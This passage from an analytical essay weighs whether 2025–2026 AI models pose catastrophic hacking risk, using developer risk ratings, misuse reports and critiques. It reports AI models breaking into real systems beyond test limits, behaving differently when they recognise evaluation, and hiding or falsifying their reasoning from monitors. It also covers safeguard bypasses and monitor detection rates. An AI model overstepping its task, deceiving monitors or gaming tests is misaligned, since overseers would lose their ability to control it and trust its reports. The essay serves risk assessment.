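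According to the February report, the company prioritises dangers that combine high damage with high likelihood. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have historically been rare or less damaging, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that. It also sets a very high bar for "catastrophic", giving "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. Hacking would rank low by these criteria, since even NotPetya did not destabilise the world. It remains an open question whether AI now gives a specific reason to expect something worse.

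A low rating in these reports is therefore not a finding that hackers cannot cause a catastrophe with Claude. It is still relevant, because a model that breaks into systems on its own initiative could do the same kind of damage as one that follows a hacker's orders. Anthropic's ratings of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, have risen over the past year:

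| Date | Models assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2 | Low |
| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | Low |

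Alongside the April rating, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant safety risks at that level of ability, but wrote that the same rigour would not be enough for stronger models. In June, Anthropic's summary for Mythos 5 first gave the rating as "low", which Anthropic then corrected to "very low". By mid-August, the rating had risen to "low".

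Anthropic attributes the August increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in tests of hacking ability. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet.

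AISI observed something similar when it asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking.

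These incidents are good evidence that a model can do unwanted things while pursuing an assigned task, but weaker evidence about what the public version would do, because testers had switched off some of the model's protections.

Outside opinion on the November rating is mixed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of AI developers' safety documents, tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", and he rejects the company's conclusion about automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already found that Anthropic did not adequately support its February conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

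Another difficulty is that Mythos 5.2 often recognises when Anthropic is testing it. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the model's awareness of a test appeared to influence a specific choice in 43% of the transcripts from one audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is.

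### Sceptics, moderates and alarmed insiders

Some security experts share the safety researchers' conclusion but think even the serious reports exaggerate. Kevin Beaumont, for example, thought existing security products could deal with GTG-1002's methods. On this view, better models will not matter much as long as companies take basic security precautions. The safety researchers' conclusion is more likely to change, because they usually expect the danger to grow as models improve.

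A middle position is that AI makes hacking more common without making individual attacks much worse. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic argues that AI lowers the cost and skill an attack requires while "leaving potential payoffs largely unchanged". A criminal can sell Alder Freight's customer database for the same price whether a person or an AI agent stole it. The criminal may now steal from 30 companies instead of one, but the damage to each is limited.

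Others think the danger is already unacceptable. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They say that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

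The employees mainly worry that people will lose the ability to check what the models are doing. Researchers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version for the monitors. If so, a test that finds no dangerous plan is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

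The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it. But neither company rejected the concern in its published reply. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back.

The employees' fears are compatible with Anthropic's low rating for Mythos 5.2, because the fears are about stronger models that the companies have not released. Someone could accept the rating and still want to stop training the next model.

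Martin quotes a June 2026 warning from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that leading models would probably transform both attack and defence within months. This was a forecast, so it is compatible with the view that the models available that June were not yet catastrophically dangerous.

### The argument in four premises

Few people who hold the judgment set out a complete argument for it as applied to hacking. A reasonable reconstruction has four premises:

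1. A catastrophe caused by hackers requires a model that can defeat well-defended critical systems largely by itself, or one that gives many attackers the abilities of the most capable states.
2. The models that attackers can use do neither.
3. Safeguards and monitoring stop most of the worst attempts.
4. Defenders gain enough from AI to offset the rest.

If the first two premises are true, the conclusion follows even if the safeguards are useless. Safeguards and defenders' gains start to matter once a model might be strong enough to cause a catastrophe.

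The argument has come to depend more on safeguards since 2025. People could point to Claude's invented results and its need for human approval when GTG-1002 used Claude Code. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it stated in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that without safeguards, the model's abilities in areas like cybersecurity "could be misused to cause serious damage". Serious damage is not necessarily catastrophic, but the company was no longer relying on its public model being too weak to do much harm.

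### Whether a catastrophe needs such a strong model

The first premise makes sense if a catastrophe means an attack on a power grid or a national payment system, because experienced staff defend those systems. One objection is that many smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe. But criminals would have to rob a million companies of $200,000 each to reach $200 billion, the lowest reading of OpenAI's threshold. No campaign reported so far has come close to that scale, including those that used agents throughout.

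The objection is stronger when one break-in affects many organisations. An attacker who compromises a widely used program, for example, can harm thousands of companies at once. It would still take about 65 attacks as costly as the one on Change Healthcare, or 20 as costly as NotPetya, to reach $200 billion.

Those examples also cast doubt on the words "well-defended". The Change Healthcare and NotPetya attackers did enormous damage by finding a weak point on which many other organisations depended. To help with such an attack, a model would only have to search many suppliers and find a weak one, not defeat the best defences.

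How much this matters depends on the threshold. Neither attack came close to OpenAI's figure, so the premise that a catastrophe needs something stronger may be right at that scale. The premise is much less convincing under California's $1 billion threshold, because ordinary methods have already caused losses that large. California's other conditions would exclude many such attacks, but they concern how the AI was involved, and meeting them would not make an attack harder to carry out.

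The premise also leaves out the attackers' motives. The hacker who broke into Mexican government networks copied records but, according to Gambit, could have destroyed them. Criminals usually want something they can sell, and spies want to remain unnoticed. Neither group has caused a catastrophe with AI, but that is only partly evidence about what the models can do, because someone who wanted destruction might do much more damage with the same access.

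A better version of the premise is that a catastrophe requires an attacker who wants to cause one and can disrupt systems that very many people depend on. AI is one way to gain that ability, and a capable state may already have it.

### What attackers' models can do

The evidence from 2025 and early 2026 mostly supports the second premise. GTG-1002 needed people to make the main decisions, and the FortiGate attacker failed against good defences. Neither had a model that could defeat good defences on its own.

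The harder question is whether AI gives many attackers the abilities of the best states. David Agranovich of Google thinks AI is giving "state-grade" abilities to people who could never have built them, as the commercial spyware industry did. Anthropic writes that states and smaller groups now have access to "the same set of advanced capabilities". Taken literally, this would mean one of the two conditions for a catastrophe has already been met.

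But states vary greatly in ability. A well-organised criminal with an AI agent can now imitate a routine espionage operation, which may use stolen passwords and deceptive emails. The most capable states can also spend years on a single target, recruit insiders and develop several zero-days for one operation. The techniques in Anthropic's 2026 collection are familiar, so they are better evidence that AI has spread the abilities of an ordinary state operation than those of the most capable states.

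The Hunan group, GTG-10007, comes closest to an exception. Its agents studied a major intrusion-detection product and found several previously unknown flaws, or zero-days, which the group confirmed in its own laboratory. A separate workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a single month. Finding such flaws used to require scarce specialists, but two members of this group were undergraduates.

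The damage the group did was less impressive than its research. It targeted about 50 organisations, and its reported successes include obtaining student data from an education company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic also reports that the group tried to exploit equipment belonging to several governments. A working exploit still has to get the attacker to something valuable, and Anthropic does not report that the group gained access this way.

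All the hackers in that collection used Anthropic's weaker models, and the evidence is now dated. In April 2026, Mythos Preview proved far better than Opus 4.6 at building exploits. By September, Anthropic's generally available Opus 5.5 matched or beat the newer, restricted Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test the company reported. We can therefore infer very little about what attackers could do with Opus 5.5 from evidence about what they could do with the models of autumn 2025.

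Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 somewhat supports the premise, because the company saw no sign that the model could develop new kinds of attack. But NotPetya and the Change Healthcare attack required neither Opus 5.5's level of help nor a new kind of attack. The premise also concerns the models attackers "can use", which for the strongest public models depends on how well the safeguards work.

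### What the safeguards can and cannot show

To stop misuse, developers train models to refuse harmful requests and run classifiers, separate programs that flag unacceptable requests and answers. When a request triggered Fable 5's safeguards, a weaker model answered instead. Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously, so they sometimes caught harmless requests, but on average they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Investigators also look for patterns of misuse and ban accounts.

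Trained refusals alone may not be enough. In tests without the extra protections Anthropic adds for customers, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company evaluated. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work. The two results are probably connected, since attackers and defenders make many of the same requests. The low refusal rate makes the classifiers more important.

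The best evidence that the safeguards work is that Anthropic found no one using its Fable or Mythos models for malicious hacking in the period to August 2026, although criminals such as GTG-50020 wanted its strongest models.

This finding is encouraging, but it covers less than 12 weeks of public use, because Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. The model was also unavailable for part of that time. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the US government imposed export controls because somebody had found a way past the model's safeguards. The model returned around the start of July with a classifier that blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, but this figure doesn't measure how many other techniques remain.

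Anthropic also reports one misuse, which did not involve hacking. Somebody used a Fable or Mythos model for illicit distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Distillation can pass some of a model's abilities to one without safeguards, so the models could help a hacker indirectly even though Anthropic found that nobody had used them for hacking.

A more basic problem is that a developer can only count the misuse it detects. If a company bans 50 dangerous groups in a year, it may have caught 50 out of 55 or 50 out of 500, and its list of cases would look the same. Even complete figures on bans, which Anthropic's September report lacks, would not show how many groups went undetected.

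Some known cases suggest detection can be slow. GTG-1002 used Claude for up to two weeks before Anthropic noticed, and the Mexican government thefts lasted much longer. The hacktivist GTG-50029 ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys, and mixed the attacks with the traffic of the keys' real owners.

Developers can also overlook problems in their own systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had entered real systems during tests, and found three. It later discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January 2026. Anthropic had missed this case for about seven months, even though it happened in the company's own tests and nobody was trying to hide it. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, sent 9.2 million for closer review, and found no further case of similar severity.

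*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's latest risk assessment, describes another oversight. Anthropic disclosed that for 11 months it had not noticed a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. This shows that a developer can believe a safeguard is working when part of it is not, though it does not show that Anthropic's hacking classifiers had a similar gap.

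Planted attacks would be a better test of detection, because the tester knows how many there are. Anthropic ran such a test on a monitor that checks its employees' coding agents. The monitor caught 91% of 187 artificial attack scenarios, though in practice it checked only a sample of the agents' actions. Measuring the detection rate for hacking by customers in the same way would give better evidence about the third premise than collecting more notable cases.

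Two groups of attackers can avoid the developer's safeguards altogether. The developer cannot monitor or ban people who run open-weight models, and states may be able to steal a closed model and run it themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its protections against model theft did not extend to state-sponsored programmes that specifically targeted the company. These two groups are also among the attackers most likely to have the skill and patience for a catastrophic attack.

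The safeguards probably keep many criminals from using the strongest public models, or at least make those models less useful to them. There isn't enough evidence to claim that they stop most of the worst attempts, because nobody knows how many there are.

### Whether defenders gain enough

The fourth premise holds only if defenders repair weaknesses before attackers use them. The public repair figures do not yet support this for open-source software, but they do not refute the premise either, because they leave out much of the work that large companies do on their own products.

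Defenders' average gains are a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe. If Mozilla repairs hundreds of flaws in Firefox, millions of people become safer, but a hospital supplier with an unprotected login page remains as exposed as before. Defenders' gains have to reach the weak points on which many others depend if they are to offset the danger. The premise that they do is most plausible for software that updates itself and least plausible for equipment that nobody maintains.

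### Which models count, and when

People sometimes disagree about "current models" because they have different models in mind. A hacker in 2025 could use the public models of that year. By December 2026, a developer's employees may be thinking of a model that no customer has seen. The reasons for expecting no catastrophe also differ:

| Models | Who can use them | What mainly limits the danger | Main reason for doubt |
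|---|---|---|---|
| Public models of autumn 2025 | Anyone | False results and the need for human decisions | Some misuse probably went unnoticed |
| Public models of late 2026, such as Fable 5.2 | Anyone, with safeguards | Classifiers and monitoring | Nobody knows how much misuse they miss |
| Restricted models, such as Mythos 5.2 | Approved organisations | Checks on users | An attacker may steal a user's access |
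| Internal models | The developer's staff and its agents | Containment and protection against theft | Agents have left tests, and states may steal models |
| Open-weight models | Anyone, usually without monitoring | They trail the best closed models | They may soon catch up, and nobody can recall them |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for hacking and biology, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. The argument that Fable is not catastrophically dangerous therefore depends mostly on its safeguards.

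Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic had an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it. Outside hackers cannot use such a model unless they steal it or gain access to the company's systems, so internal models are less relevant to a campaign like GTG-1002. But the developer's own agents can still do harm, and Mills notes that unreleased models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face.

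Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also covers Model 2, which customers could not buy, in its "low" rating. It lists several ways the assessment could be wrong, including that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and that abilities might change suddenly as models grow. Employees who worried about newer internal models in November may have been seeing such a change, or they may have given more weight to the same uncertainties than the report did.

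Timing especially matters for open-weight models. If AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models with similar abilities would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned against this kind of prediction, but anyone judging in December 2026 whether current models are catastrophically dangerous needs more than evidence from the spring. They also need test results for the newest open-weight models.

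The judgment is therefore easiest to defend for the public models of autumn 2025, because their weaknesses are well documented and more than a year has passed without a known catastrophe involving them. It is harder to defend for the strongest models of late 2026, because it depends on safeguards with an unknown failure rate and on internal tests that outsiders cannot repeat. The judgment does not cover future models.

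### Modest harm and strong warnings

A campaign can do little damage and still be good evidence that worse is coming. Suppose an intruder breaks into the company that supplies Alder Freight's scheduling software and uses an update to steal one delivery timetable. Alder loses almost nothing, but 3,000 other companies install the same updates, and the intruder could have stopped all their lorries.

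The strength of a warning depends on how much more likely the event would be if the danger were real than if it were not. Suppose that in November 2025, before hearing of GTG-1002, a reader gave a 10% chance to the claim that agents would soon carry out whole attacks without human help. The reader thinks a campaign like GTG-1002 has a 90% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Hearing of the campaign should then raise the reader's estimate to 25% (0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3)).

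The small number of confirmed break-ins should hardly change that estimate, because early attempts would probably have limited success whether or not agents were about to become fully autonomous. Critics who pointed to the few successes had a good argument that the harm was limited, but a much weaker one against the warning about fully autonomous agents.

People who already knew of New York University's automated ransomware experiment had less to learn from GTG-1002. For them, the campaign mainly showed that real attackers were willing to use such a system and could make it work on live networks. The report may therefore have surprised specialists much less than it did the public.

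A warning is more serious if whatever limited the damage is likely to disappear. Claude's false results hindered GTG-1002, but a year later Google found exploit_agent, which can apparently run without an operator. The 2025 warning was largely right about autonomy. But if a campaign fails because the victim has repaired its software and checks every login, better models may help the next attacker much less.

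The same warning was weaker evidence about catastrophe. To cause damage on a national scale, an attacker needs not just autonomy but also a target that many people depend on and a reason to disrupt it. GTG-1002 was a spying operation, so it gave little evidence about either.

The claim that small incidents warn of catastrophe can be tested only if it predicts what should happen next. If AI is bringing catastrophic hacking closer, attackers should increasingly succeed against organisations that patch their software promptly and protect their logins, and small groups should begin to disrupt services as well as steal data. If better models instead lead to more thefts from the same kinds of poorly defended victims, the evidence would favour the view that the harm will be serious but limited.
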